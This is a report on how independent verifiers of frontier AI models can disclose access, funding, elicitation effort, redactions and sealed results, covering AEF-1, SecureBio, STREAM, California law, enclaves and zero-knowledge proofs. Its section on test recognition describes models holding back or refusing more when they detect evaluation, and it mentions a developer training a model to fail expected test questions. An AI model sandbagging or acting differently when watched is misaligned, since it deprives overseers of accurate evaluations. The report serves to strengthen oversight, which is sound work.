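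The AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event listed speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio, has issued its own standard, AEF-1, titled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates version 1 to 4 December 2025.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1's conditions. Evaluators need at least the freedom to question the model in an open-ended way, and ideally a view of its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 also recommends that developers share background such as their internal test results and known vulnerabilities.

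AEF-1 calls for "enough" time but doesn't say how many days that is. A single standard could hardly set one number for tests of biology, hacking and deception, but if a verifier reports only that it met AEF-1, readers can't tell whether it had six days or sixty. Meeting the standard also depends on developers. Evaluators can keep control of their own conclusions, but they need developers to give them time and a version of the model without refusal training.

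SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, has published more specific rules for its own work. They postdate the report on GPT-5.5.

- On access, it tests versions as close as possible to the ones the public will get, and also asks for versions without filters or safety training. It discloses which version it used for each test, and states in its public report if its access was too limited to assess something relevant.
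- On independence, it controls the analysis and the writing as well as the methods, though developers can check the report for business secrets before publication.
- On money, it sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes accepts nothing. It promises to disclose which in every public report, along with other conflicts of interest, and never takes funding that depends on the result.

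Under its access rule, SecureBio promises to ask for a version of the model without safety training and to disclose what it received, but not to report requests that the developer turned down. Readers of the GPT-5.5 report therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI refused to provide such a version, had none ready, or was never asked. One added sentence would make this clearer: "We requested a version without refusal training and did not receive one."

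The funding rule could easily also require verifiers to publish the share of their yearly income that comes from the developer. Otherwise, a verifier that gets 5% of its income from a developer and one that gets 80% would both disclose "funding received", though only the second would be in serious trouble if the developer left. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, since charitable money has filled the funding gap so far but is unpredictable. A verifier paid from a common fund would have less reason to please any one company.

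Even then, the developer would decide who tests its next model. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators are independent only if they can keep testing over time and test aggressively without risking their access. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. Most of those projects were far poorer than SecureBio, and they were not testing for weapons, but any verifier that needs a developer's invitation has the same weakness. Such a verifier could at least disclose whether it has a contractual right to test the next version.

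Readers also need to know what the developer wanted from the verifier. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists several purposes for outside work, including confirming the company's own claims, adding independent methods and supplying expertise the company lacks. A verifier hired to rerun a company's tests will tend to miss what the company missed. It also matters whether the verifier worked on the developer's premises or devices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much developer control over an assessor's notes and records can undermine the assessor's independence, or the appearance of it.

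A developer's advice on prompting is a milder case. OpenAI knows its models better than any outsider, and a verifier that ignored its suggestions would probably get weaker results. But if the verifier used only those suggestions, the developer would in effect have chosen how well its model did. The verifier should disclose whether its own methods worked better than the developer's.

### The dispute over publishing elicitation methods

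Everything so far can be published with little risk. The testers' techniques are harder to publish safely, because a reader who knows exactly how they got the strongest results from a model can judge their skill but can also copy their methods.

The Frontier Model Forum put "model enhancements", its term for elicitation techniques, in the tier for trusted networks. It wrote in March 2025 that publishing the techniques would help others interpret and reproduce results, but could also help malicious users and draw attention to dangerous abilities. Many of the experts it consulted wanted the techniques made public. The Forum found too little consensus for publication, and suggested that evaluators instead publish an estimate of effort, such as hours spent, or general principles, such as the use of tools.

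The two sides may have different techniques in mind. Letting a model try several times, think for longer or use a search engine are widely known techniques, so a verifier reveals nothing sensitive by saying it used them. Publishing a method for overcoming a model's refusals would help people misuse it. Testers do not need such a method if the developer gives them a version without refusal training, so better access would remove much of what is dangerous to publish. Some would remain, because training a model further on hazardous material is also an elicitation technique, and the details of that should stay private.

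NAAIMES asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. It doesn't specify who they should be, and its guidance covers only software-graded tests, not manual sessions like SecureBio's. A verifier could reserve the full record for a vetted expert and publish a list of the general methods it used.

The testers' qualifications raise a smaller version of the same problem. Readers need to know that the testers were competent both in the science and at working with language models, but a list of their exact specialities would show which branches of biology the verifier considered worth checking. The Forum accepts that evaluators may describe testers only in general terms if the results are worrying. "Three people with doctorates and at least ten years in the laboratory, one of whom has tested models full-time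 for two years" would be enough for most readers.

### What hours reveal without the technique

Suppose one approach in a hundred would bring out a dangerous ability, and testers try three unrelated approaches an hour. After 20 hours they have tried 60, and the chance that they have missed the ability is still about 55%. After 100 hours it is about 5%. In this case, readers can learn a great deal from the number of hours.

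The calculation fails if the approaches are alike. A team that spends 100 hours rewording the same question may have made one real attempt. Extra hours also don't help much if the model refuses throughout, as the two SecureBio specialists found. The Forum's suggestion is still better than silence, mainly because it would show readers when an inability claim rests on, say, three hours of work and deserves little trust. A large number of hours is only weakly reassuring.

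A verifier that reports the hours it spent can make that figure more informative by showing what the hours achieved. Suppose the invented verifier developed its methods on 100 practice tasks, separate from the 200 it reports.

| Hours of elicitation so far | Best score on the practice tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 40 | 59% |
| 80 | 61% |
| 160 | 62% |

The last 80 hours added one point, so this team had nearly run out of ways to improve the score. If the score had risen from 50% to 62% in those hours, readers should expect that more work would have raised it again. The table reveals roughly how long a skilled team needs, but not what the team did. A method that nobody on the team thought of could still raise the score, so a second team's attempt would be more informative than doubling the first team's hours.

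The practice tasks have to be separate from the ones used for the final score. NAAIMES calls tuning on the scored questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. If ten prompts are equally good and the model's true rate with each is 62%, the best of ten independent runs on 200 tasks would score about 67% by luck alone, which is above the verifier's threshold of 65%. The inflation would be smaller, but still present, if all ten prompts were tested on the same tasks. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. A verifier with only 200 tasks would then have about 50 for the final score, and its margin of error would grow from 7 points to 13.

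Outsiders can check a verifier's competence directly if the verifier also runs a public test. NAAIMES recommends comparing results with the developer's published scores, because a faulty setup can weaken a model without anyone noticing. The invented verifier could write, "With the same setup, we came within two points of the developer's published score on a public mathematics test." Anyone with access to the released model could repeat that test. A verifier whose result was 15 points below the developer's would have to explain why anyone should trust its low score on the hidden tasks.

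### Whether the model recognised the test

Even skilled testers with plenty of time can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It might refuse more often or hold back, and so look safer than it would in ordinary use. NAAIMES lists this among the common problems evaluators should expect. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo, an outside evaluator of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, raised this concern about the model's low rate of deception. That case concerned honesty and does not show that models hide what they know about biology.

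Models sometimes remark that a question looks like an evaluation, and testers can use software to search thousands of transcripts for such remarks if people check a sample of its findings. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any they find and discuss the effect on the result. But a model that makes no such remark may still have recognised the test, and measuring silent recognition remains an open research problem. The statement "We found no sign of test awareness" is therefore weak, and weaker still if the verifier could not read the model's reasoning.

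Suppose the invented verifier searches its 200 transcripts and finds 30 in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested. The model solved 12 of those 30 tasks (40%) and 112 of the other 170 (66%). The gap could mean that the model held back, or that the harder tasks looked more artificial. To find out, the verifier rewrites the 30 tasks to look like ordinary requests and runs them again. If the model now solves 19, its total rises from 124 to 131, one above the threshold of 130. A gain of seven could be luck, so the verifier should also rewrite 30 tasks where the model made no such remark and see whether it solves more of those too.

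The verifier can safely publish all these counts. It should withhold the wording that gave the test away, since later models may read the report in training and learn what to look for. If it did not check, it should say so. SecureBio does not mention the question in the main text of its report on GPT-5.5, so readers cannot tell whether its scientists looked and found nothing or did not look.

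## Redaction notes, second readers and what the law requires

When a report leaves out a subject, readers cannot tell whether the testers ignored it, looked and found nothing, or found something and removed it. A redaction note shows whether anyone removed material, what kind, why, and whether the verifier thinks the gap matters.

The simplest redaction note is a short description put in place of the removed text. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio quoted an answer in which the model refused a request and then partly fulfilled it, replacing the hazardous words with descriptions such as "several examples of correct answers". Readers can see where text is missing and what kind of text it was. They can also see that the refusal contained useful information, which was SecureBio's point. But a verifier can only mark gaps this way in passages it prints. If it removes a whole test, readers won't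 see a gap, so it also needs a note that covers the entire report.

SecureBio has since promised that whenever it redacts anything, it will state whether the redactions "materially affect" its conclusions. It also bans developers from redacting unfavourable findings.

### When a missing part matters

"Materially affect" can mean two things. In the broad sense, almost every redaction is material, because the conclusion rests on the hidden evidence. For example, the invented verifier's total of 124 comes entirely from transcripts that nobody outside can read. In the narrower sense, which is the one readers need, a redaction is material if a competent person who saw the full version would take a different view of the model.

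Suppose last year's model also solved 124 of the 200 tasks, and the verifier publishes only the totals.

| Group | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 |
| B | 38 | 38 |
| C | 31 | 31 |
| D | 35 | 15 |
| All | 124 | 124 |

"No change since last year" would accurately describe the totals. But if group A contains the most worrying tasks, the statement would be badly misleading, and the hidden breakdown would be material. The verifier could correct the impression without revealing the breakdown by adding that results moved by more than ten tasks in at least one group. If the verifier had promised beforehand to say in every statement whether this had happened, the added sentence would not identify the group.

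If a verifier finds that its redactions materially affect a conclusion, it should usually rewrite the conclusion to fit the full evidence, even if the new wording is vaguer. Otherwise it would be publishing a conclusion along with a warning not to rely on it. Readers should therefore expect nearly every report to include the sentence "our redactions do not materially affect our conclusions". That makes the sentence weak evidence when it comes only from the verifier, which is judging its own omissions.

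The verifier can make the note more useful by treating each kind of omission separately. This example note covers the three kinds of material that the fictional verifier withholds.

| Withheld | Reason | Effect on the verdict | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the 200 answers | Misuse | The verdict rests on them; a second reader has checked them | No date set |
| Wording of the 100 practice tasks | Contamination, because the tasks are still in use | None | When the verifier retires the tasks |
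| Name of an earlier model version | The developer's commercial secrecy | None | In two years |

### STREAM's rule for sensitive omissions

A second reader is an independent party who sees the withheld material and states publicly whether the published version represents it fairly. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues, gives developers a reason to use one, because a report loses no credit for omitting sensitive details if it meets two conditions. The evaluators must confirm in the report that they shared those specific details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must provide an attestation relevant to those details. Evaluators can use this rule for any omission they reasonably believe serves the public interest, including ones that STREAM does not flag as sensitive.

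McCaslin and colleagues use cases from other industries to explain why a company's own word is not enough. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. In both cases the company held evidence that outsiders lacked. STREAM gives credit only for what appears in the model report itself, so the second reader's statement has to appear there too, which also keeps it from getting lost.

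The weak point is the phrase "relevant to this information". A government institute could arguably satisfy it by writing "We received the files described in section 4", which shows only that the files arrived. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI audits, gives a fuller list of what to include: who the auditor is, the scope, the method, the resources the auditor could use, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. A second reader's statement needs all of these, but two points need special care.

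A second reader should check that the files are complete and that the summary matches them. If the verifier ran the test five times and put only the run with the mildest result in the folder, a second reader who saw only that folder would approve a misleading summary in good faith. The second reader therefore needs the log of every run, and should state whether anything in the log is missing from the files.

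The other is whether the second reader checks the grades that could change the verdict. The invented model is six tasks below the threshold of 130. If the second reader regraded 40 answers at random and disagreed with one grade, the verifier could still have misgraded more than 20 of the 200, enough to reverse the verdict. Regrading the 76 answers that the verifier marked wrong would be far more useful, because only errors among those could lift the model to the threshold.

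With that in mind, the second reader's statement for the invented verifier might read as follows.

> We are a statistician and a biologist. A university chose us from a list that the verifier does not control, and the verifier paid us a fixed fee before we began. Neither of us has worked for the verifier or the developer. We read the full report, the 200 tasks, the transcripts and the log of every test run. Every run in the log is also in the files. We regraded all 76 answers that the verifier had marked wrong and would have accepted two of them, which would raise the total to 126, still below the threshold of 130. The public version omits the three kinds of material listed in its redaction note, and we agree with the reason given for each. We found nothing in the omitted material that would lead a careful reader to a different view of the model. One of us would have written "cannot be ruled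 out" instead of "not crossed", because the score is so close to the threshold. We did not test the model ourselves, and we did not check that the tested version is the one on sale. The verifier read this statement for hazardous content and could not change our conclusions.

The disagreement about wording is worth printing. McCaslin and colleagues ask that model reports describe notable disagreements over how to interpret results, and readers will trust a second reader more if they can see that it was free to disagree. The statement reveals almost nothing sensitive, because anyone can work out the number of wrong answers, 76, from the published score, and mentioning the two grading errors does not identify a task.

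A second reader can confirm only that a summary matches the evidence. If the verifier prompted the model badly, the second reader would still find the log complete and the summary accurate. The statement should therefore make clear whether its writers also judged the quality of the test, or only the reporting.

### Findings that reach the public through the developer

A developer may also summarise a verifier's findings for the public. The biology section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 summarises work by two outside bodies, SecureBio and the US government's CAISI. SecureBio published its own report, so readers can compare it with OpenAI's summary.

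| Subject | OpenAI's card | SecureBio's report |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals compared with earlier OpenAI models | "stronger guardrails" than the previous leading model | "consistent with" models such as GPT-5.4 |
| Whether testers could weaken refusals | Not mentioned | Yes, in some cases |
| Useful information inside refusals | Not mentioned | Found in three parts of the assessment |
| Resistance to a determined user | Not systematically tested | Not systematically tested |
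| Potential to help experts plan | "remains a critical biosecurity consideration" | The same words |

The card keeps SecureBio's most uncomfortable conclusion word for word, along with SecureBio's admission about what it had not tested. But each of the three differences makes the model look safer in the card than in SecureBio's account. SecureBio may have changed its mind between drafts, or it may have supplied the card's wording itself, since a summary has to leave things out. Neither document explains the differences. Someone who read only the card would think the refusals had improved since GPT-5.4, while SecureBio's report describes them as much the same.

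SecureBio now promises in its rules to publish its own report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Readers can then see differences like these, but only if they look at both documents.

The card's account of CAISI's biology work is much shorter. OpenAI reports that CAISI found no "broad increase" over GPT-5, worked with other parts of the US government, and tested two versions, one representative of the launch model and one with reduced refusals. The card does not give the number of scenarios, any scores, or the time CAISI spent. For CAISI's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on two kinds of test and that experts saw a marginal improvement over a named model.

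The biology results may be more sensitive, which would justify the difference. But the card has no redaction note on this passage, so readers cannot tell whether CAISI withheld the details, OpenAI cut them, or CAISI never produced them. It would help a great deal if the card included one signed sentence from CAISI: "We have read this summary of our work, and it omits nothing that would change its meaning." CAISI would then act as a second reader of OpenAI's text, and it would need no new access because it already knows the results.

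### California's rules and Europe's code

California has turned parts of this practice into law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies mainly to the largest developers of frontier models. Two more laws followed in September 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Withheld material | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | Large frontier developers | Describe and justify redactions; keep full versions for at least five years | Not required |
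| SB 813 (2026) | Verifiers that the state designates | The same duties, but only for yearly reports about the verifier itself | Voluntary |
| AB 1405 (2026) | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit, from 2029 | No rule in the official summary | Auditors must register and sign a dated statement |

SB 53 allows a developer to redact public documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains that the developer must also describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal. According to LexBlog, a legal commentary site, the developer must keep the unredacted version for at least five years.

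California's rule requires developers to give their reasons for redacting, but not to say whether the missing material would change a reader's mind. SecureBio promises to say whether missing material matters, but not to give a reason for each omission. A verifier could easily do both, as in the invented redaction note above.

Storing the unredacted version for five years helps only if somebody eventually reads it. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and keeping the originals lets investigators compare them with the public text. Officials also receive regular summaries, quarterly by default, of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The officials who read them are not second readers in STREAM's sense, because they have no duty to publish an opinion on whether the public account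 is fair.

An earlier version of SB 53 came closer to requiring a second reader. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Within 30 days, the auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary that "fairly presents, in all material respects, the outcome of the audit". Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed, and the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists third-party audits among the provisions that did not survive. Even that earlier version would have exempted the auditor's summary from public records requests.

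Audits under that version would also have measured companies against their own safety policies, which are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Seven companies scored zero on involving even their internal auditors. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its policy even if the policy committed it to very little.

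SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations" that the state can designate as competent to assess AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced the signing of his bill and called it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the application requirements. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) repeats the duties to describe and justify redactions and keep originals for five years. Those duties apply to the yearly report in which a verifier describes its methods, governance and funding, but not to what it publishes about a particular model. Under the statute, no developer has to hire a verifier.

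From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in the state to register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor must give the audited company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law. The statement goes to the company and covers the audit procedure, not any public summary. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If officials read AB 1405 the same way, it may not apply to a verifier that only measures a model's knowledge of biology.

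In Europe, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give their safety policies to the EU's AI Office. This lets regulators see documents that the public cannot and gives them a basis for enforcement. Readers outside government still need someone to tell them whether the public version is fair.

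Anthropic went further than California requires when it let METR see some unpublished material for a review of the company's claim about automated research. That review was critical, so a voluntary second reader can evidently publish an unwelcome finding. But it did not cover biology, where outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no disclosed external check. A developer that invites second readers voluntarily also chooses which claims they examine.

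### Second readers who share the verifier's friends and funders

Few people can judge tests of dangerous biology, and many of them know one another. Staff from SecureBio and METR helped write STREAM, and a developer might ask either organisation for a second reader's statement. Their involvement wasn't improper, and the standard would probably be worse without it. But someone who reviews a colleague's report this year may want that colleague's approval next year, and two people with the same training are likely to overlook the same things.

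Suppose that 10 of every 100 public summaries misrepresent the withheld evidence, and that second readers approve all the honest ones. An independent second reader who catches eight of the ten misleading summaries will approve 92, of which about 2% are misleading. A second reader with the same blind spots as the verifier might catch only two, so about 8% of the approved summaries would be misleading, barely better than the 10% with no second reader.

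Rules about money address part of the problem. Under SB 813, a company can pay a designated verifier market rates to assess it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. SecureBio follows a similar rule. Under either rule, a reviewer can still hope for another contract. The final summary of AB 1405 mentions a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. A verifier can go further than the law requires by letting a third party choose the second reader and by paying in advance.

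It can also divide the work. Checking the log, counting the results and regrading answers against a key require care more than knowledge of weapons, so a statistician from another field, who doesn't depend on biosecurity grants, could do much of this. Only judging whether a passage is too hazardous to publish requires a specialist. If the two disagree, each can publish a sentence.

The harder objection is that someone must vouch for the second reader, and someone else for that person. If a third reader were as careful as the second and made unrelated mistakes, the share of misleading summaries would fall from about 2% to about 0.4%. If the third reader came from the same small circle and missed the same things, the share would stay near 2%, so adding more similar readers would soon stop helping.

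The chain can end in checks that do not require trusting another person's word. Readers can do the arithmetic in the statement and compare the verifier's account with the developer's, as with GPT-5.5. Investigators can open the stored originals. Employees who have seen the full evidence can speak up. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and AB 1405 prohibits registered auditors from retaliating against employees who blow the whistle in specified ways.

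SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This seems to cover a developer that seriously distorts a verifier's findings in its own document, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a company's own safety policy. Under SB 813, the state must consider material misrepresentation in audit reports when it decides whether to suspend a designated verifier. An unpaid second reader from a university who never registers as an auditor would mainly risk their reputation, so readers need to know that person's name.

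## Sealed records and proofs about hidden tests

A second reader can check a public summary only against the files that the verifier hands over. Cryptography makes some kinds of tampering detectable. It lets a verifier commit to a document's exact contents long before anyone else reads it. It also lets a verifier and a developer show that a particular test gave a particular result while each keeps its own material secret.

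### How to seal a statement

A cryptographic commitment is a published code that commits its publisher to a hidden text. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code.

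Suppose the invented verifier finishes its tests in March, but its contract delays publication until September. It can seal its verdict in four steps.

1. It writes the statement: "Version 3 solved 124 of 200 tasks and has not crossed the threshold of 130."
2. It adds a string of 64 characters, each drawn at random from 16 letters and digits.
3. It runs the statement and the string together through the hash function and publishes the resulting code.
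4. In September it publishes the statement and the string. Anyone can put them through the same function and see whether the code matches.

The random string keeps readers from working out the sealed result before September. If the verifier had sealed only the words "crossed" or "not crossed", a reader could hash both and see which one matched. A score out of 200 would take at most 201 attempts. A longer sentence helps little if the verifier always uses the same template, as it should for other reasons. With the string, the number of possibilities has 78 digits, which is too many to try. The verifier has to keep the string secret until the opening and draw a new one for each statement, because a reused string, once revealed, would let readers guess the statements that are still sealed.

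A matching code proves that the verifier had fixed the text by the time the code appeared, but not that the text is true. A verifier that miscounted or lied in March could have sealed the wrong number. Sealing also does not make a vague claim easier to disprove.

Outsiders also need evidence of when the hash appeared. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of commitments to software flaws that its models have found, with 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. It warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can be sure only that the hash existed by the date of the earliest copy someone else saved. A verifier can solve this by sending each hash to an independent archive on the day it is computed.

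Some files will never be safe to publish. The verifier can still seal its transcripts and test log on the day the tests end, by publishing a code computed from them, and open them privately to a second reader months later. The second reader would first check that the files match the code, which would show that nobody had swapped in a milder set. Readers would learn this from one added sentence: "The files we read match the code that the verifier published on 3 March."

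### Sealing both answers

A dishonest verifier could seal "crossed" and "not crossed" on the same day, wait until other evidence settled the question, and open whichever had turned out right. Both codes look meaningless, so nobody would notice the second. This is called selective opening, and it also works for longer predictions. Three yes-or-no questions have only eight possible sets of answers, so a verifier that sealed all eight could always open the correct one.

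The remedy is a public register, kept by someone other than the verifier, in which every entry has an opening date that the verifier cannot change once the entry is sealed.

| Entry | Model and question | Sealed | Opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Version 3: has it crossed the threshold? | 3 March | 3 September |
| 42 | Version 3: will a trial with 400 people in each group show a gain above 20 points? | 3 March | 3 March next year |
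| 43 | Version 3: has it crossed the threshold? | 4 March | 3 September |

Readers can ask at once why entries 41 and 43 are both about the same question. Even if the verifier had disguised entry 43 with a different title, both entries would open on 3 September and readers would see the contradiction. The forced opening therefore matters more than the titles. An entry that the verifier fails to open should stay on the register, marked as unopened. Readers should ignore any sealed statement that was never on the register.

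Anthropic's ledger keeps withdrawn entries visible, with their hash and date, which prevents silent deletion. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, readers may never learn what the finding was. That may be harmless when a suspected software flaw turns out not to exist. In a register of verdicts, it would let a verifier hide its mistakes, so verifiers should have to reveal an entry's contents when they withdraw it.

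A sealed text may still be dangerous on the date fixed for opening it. The verifier can therefore seal two documents, a short statement that would be safe to publish whatever the result and an annex with the hazardous detail. On that date, the statement opens to everyone and the annex opens to a second reader. The verifier should also seal an entry for every model it tests, so that nobody can infer the result from the existence of an entry. Once the entries open, readers can score the predictions in them.

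### A hidden test on a hidden model

Sealing a record proves when the verifier wrote "124 of 200", but not that the model solved 124 tasks. One way to show that it did is to use a secure enclave, a walled-off part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot look inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this in *Attestable Audits*.

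1. The enclave starts up with software that both sides have approved, and creates a key for encrypting messages to it.
2. The chip signs a record of exactly which software is running, using a secret key that nobody can extract from it. Engineers call this record an attestation, but it is a machine's signature and not a verifier's judgment.
3. The developer and the verifier each check the signature. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the verifier sends in its encrypted tasks and grading software.
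4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a second record, which ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log.

The developer doesn't see the tasks, and the verifier doesn't see the model's weights. The log also helps with a problem in earlier examples, where verifiers tested versions that differed from the released model. A customer can send a question to an enclave that runs a model only if its hash matches the one in the log.

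Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model, on three ordinary benchmarks with 500 questions each. Their enclave could not use graphics chips, which normally run large models, so they compressed the model to fit on an ordinary processor.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
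| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that matches the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect that an enclave on graphics chips could cut the extra cost to about five times.

Even at 48 times the cost, testing a model this small is cheap. If the invented verifier's 200 tasks needed 1,000 tokens each, the test would cost about $12 instead of 24 cents, but it would take 30 hours instead of 17 minutes. The loss of accuracy is more worrying. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower, and a similar loss on a test for dangerous abilities could put a model below a threshold that the full version would cross. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that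 the two are equally capable.

### The Gemini pilot

Newer enclaves do work with graphics chips. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two outside bodies ran tests with unreleased prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that let the parties approve each other's code. Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers, and the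 testers could not see the weights.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI alone decrypted and graded its run. If so, readers must still trust AVERI's grading, even if the hardware shows which model answered which questions. Schnabl and colleagues put the grading software inside the enclave, which removes the need for that trust in tests that software can grade. It would not help with hours of open-ended conversation between scientists and a model.

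The pilot also ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers were hiding their prompts from the company that operated the computers. The enclave is meant to make that safe, but the testers have to trust its design and whoever holds the keys used to certify it. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running a test on enclaves from several manufacturers makes the result harder to fake, because readers can choose which signature to believe. It also makes secrets easier to steal, since breaking one enclave is enough to leak the model and the tasks. For hazardous biology tasks, a verifier should probably prefer a single well-studied enclave and accept weaker proof.

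Agreeing on the test may take longer than running it. OpenMined ran an earlier trial in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, using an old public model and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to move the files and run the test. Most of the remaining time was spent writing, reviewing and approving the code. A real evaluation with lawyers and security teams would take far longer.

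### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to test scores. The developer publishes the hash of its model's weights, then a proof that a model with that hash gives a stated answer to a stated question. The developer can combine the proofs for a whole test into one that reveals only the final score. Anyone can check this proof without having to trust a chip manufacturer. The method does rely on a one-off setup in which many people contribute random numbers, but the setup is secure if even one of them destroys their share.

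Producing these proofs is very slow. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, to prove a single step of a language model with 250,000 parameters, and each step produces one token. Checking the proof took under three seconds. At that proving speed, the 200,000 tokens of the invented test would take almost 18 years to prove one after another, for a model 32,000 times smaller than the one Schnabl and colleagues used. Many computers could share the work, and faster methods have appeared since, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still described such proofs as orders of magnitude slower.

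South and colleagues suggest producing proofs only on demand. The developer answers customers normally, keeps a small record of each answer, and must supply a proof for any answer that someone challenges. If challenges are random, the developer risks exposure whenever it substitutes a different model.

Their basic design hides the model but publishes the test questions. They also describe how to hide the questions, but acknowledge that readers learn nothing from a score on an unknown test alone. Such scores are useful for comparing models. If the verifier publishes the hash of its hidden task set, it can prove that last year's model solved 110 of those tasks and this year's solved 124, and readers will know that the tasks did not change in between.

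Neither enclaves nor zero-knowledge proofs can show that the test was a good one. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Either method would certify a low score even if the prompting was poor or the hidden tasks were irrelevant, such as 200 spelling questions. A developer could also train a model to fail the kinds of questions the developer expected, then sell that same model, and every check would still succeed. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the tasks and judge the testers' effort.

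### Checking warheads without seeing them

Arms control inspectors have a similar problem. They need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead, but its design is secret, and revealing it could spread knowledge of how to build one. One solution is an information barrier, a closed device that measures the object and displays only "pass" or "fail". But the inspectors may suspect that the owner rigged the device to pass everything, and the owner may suspect that it secretly records the measurements.

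In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge protocol for checking warheads that avoids recording their secret design. The review *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version with radiographic film. The owner has a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and a second object that it claims is identical. The owner prepares two films that already carry the negative image of the reference, and seals them in boxes. The inspector decides at random which box goes behind which object. When radiation passes through a genuine warhead, the warhead's image cancels the negative and leaves a flat grey film, from which the inspector learns nothing about the design.

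An owner with a fake warhead could prepare one film to match it, but would have to guess where the inspector would put that film. A wrong guess leaves a visible pattern. Each round exposes the fake half the time, so the chance of going undetected for ten rounds is less than 1 in 1,000. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) later described hardware that uses this idea. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a software prototype that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads under a treaty, so far only in simulation.

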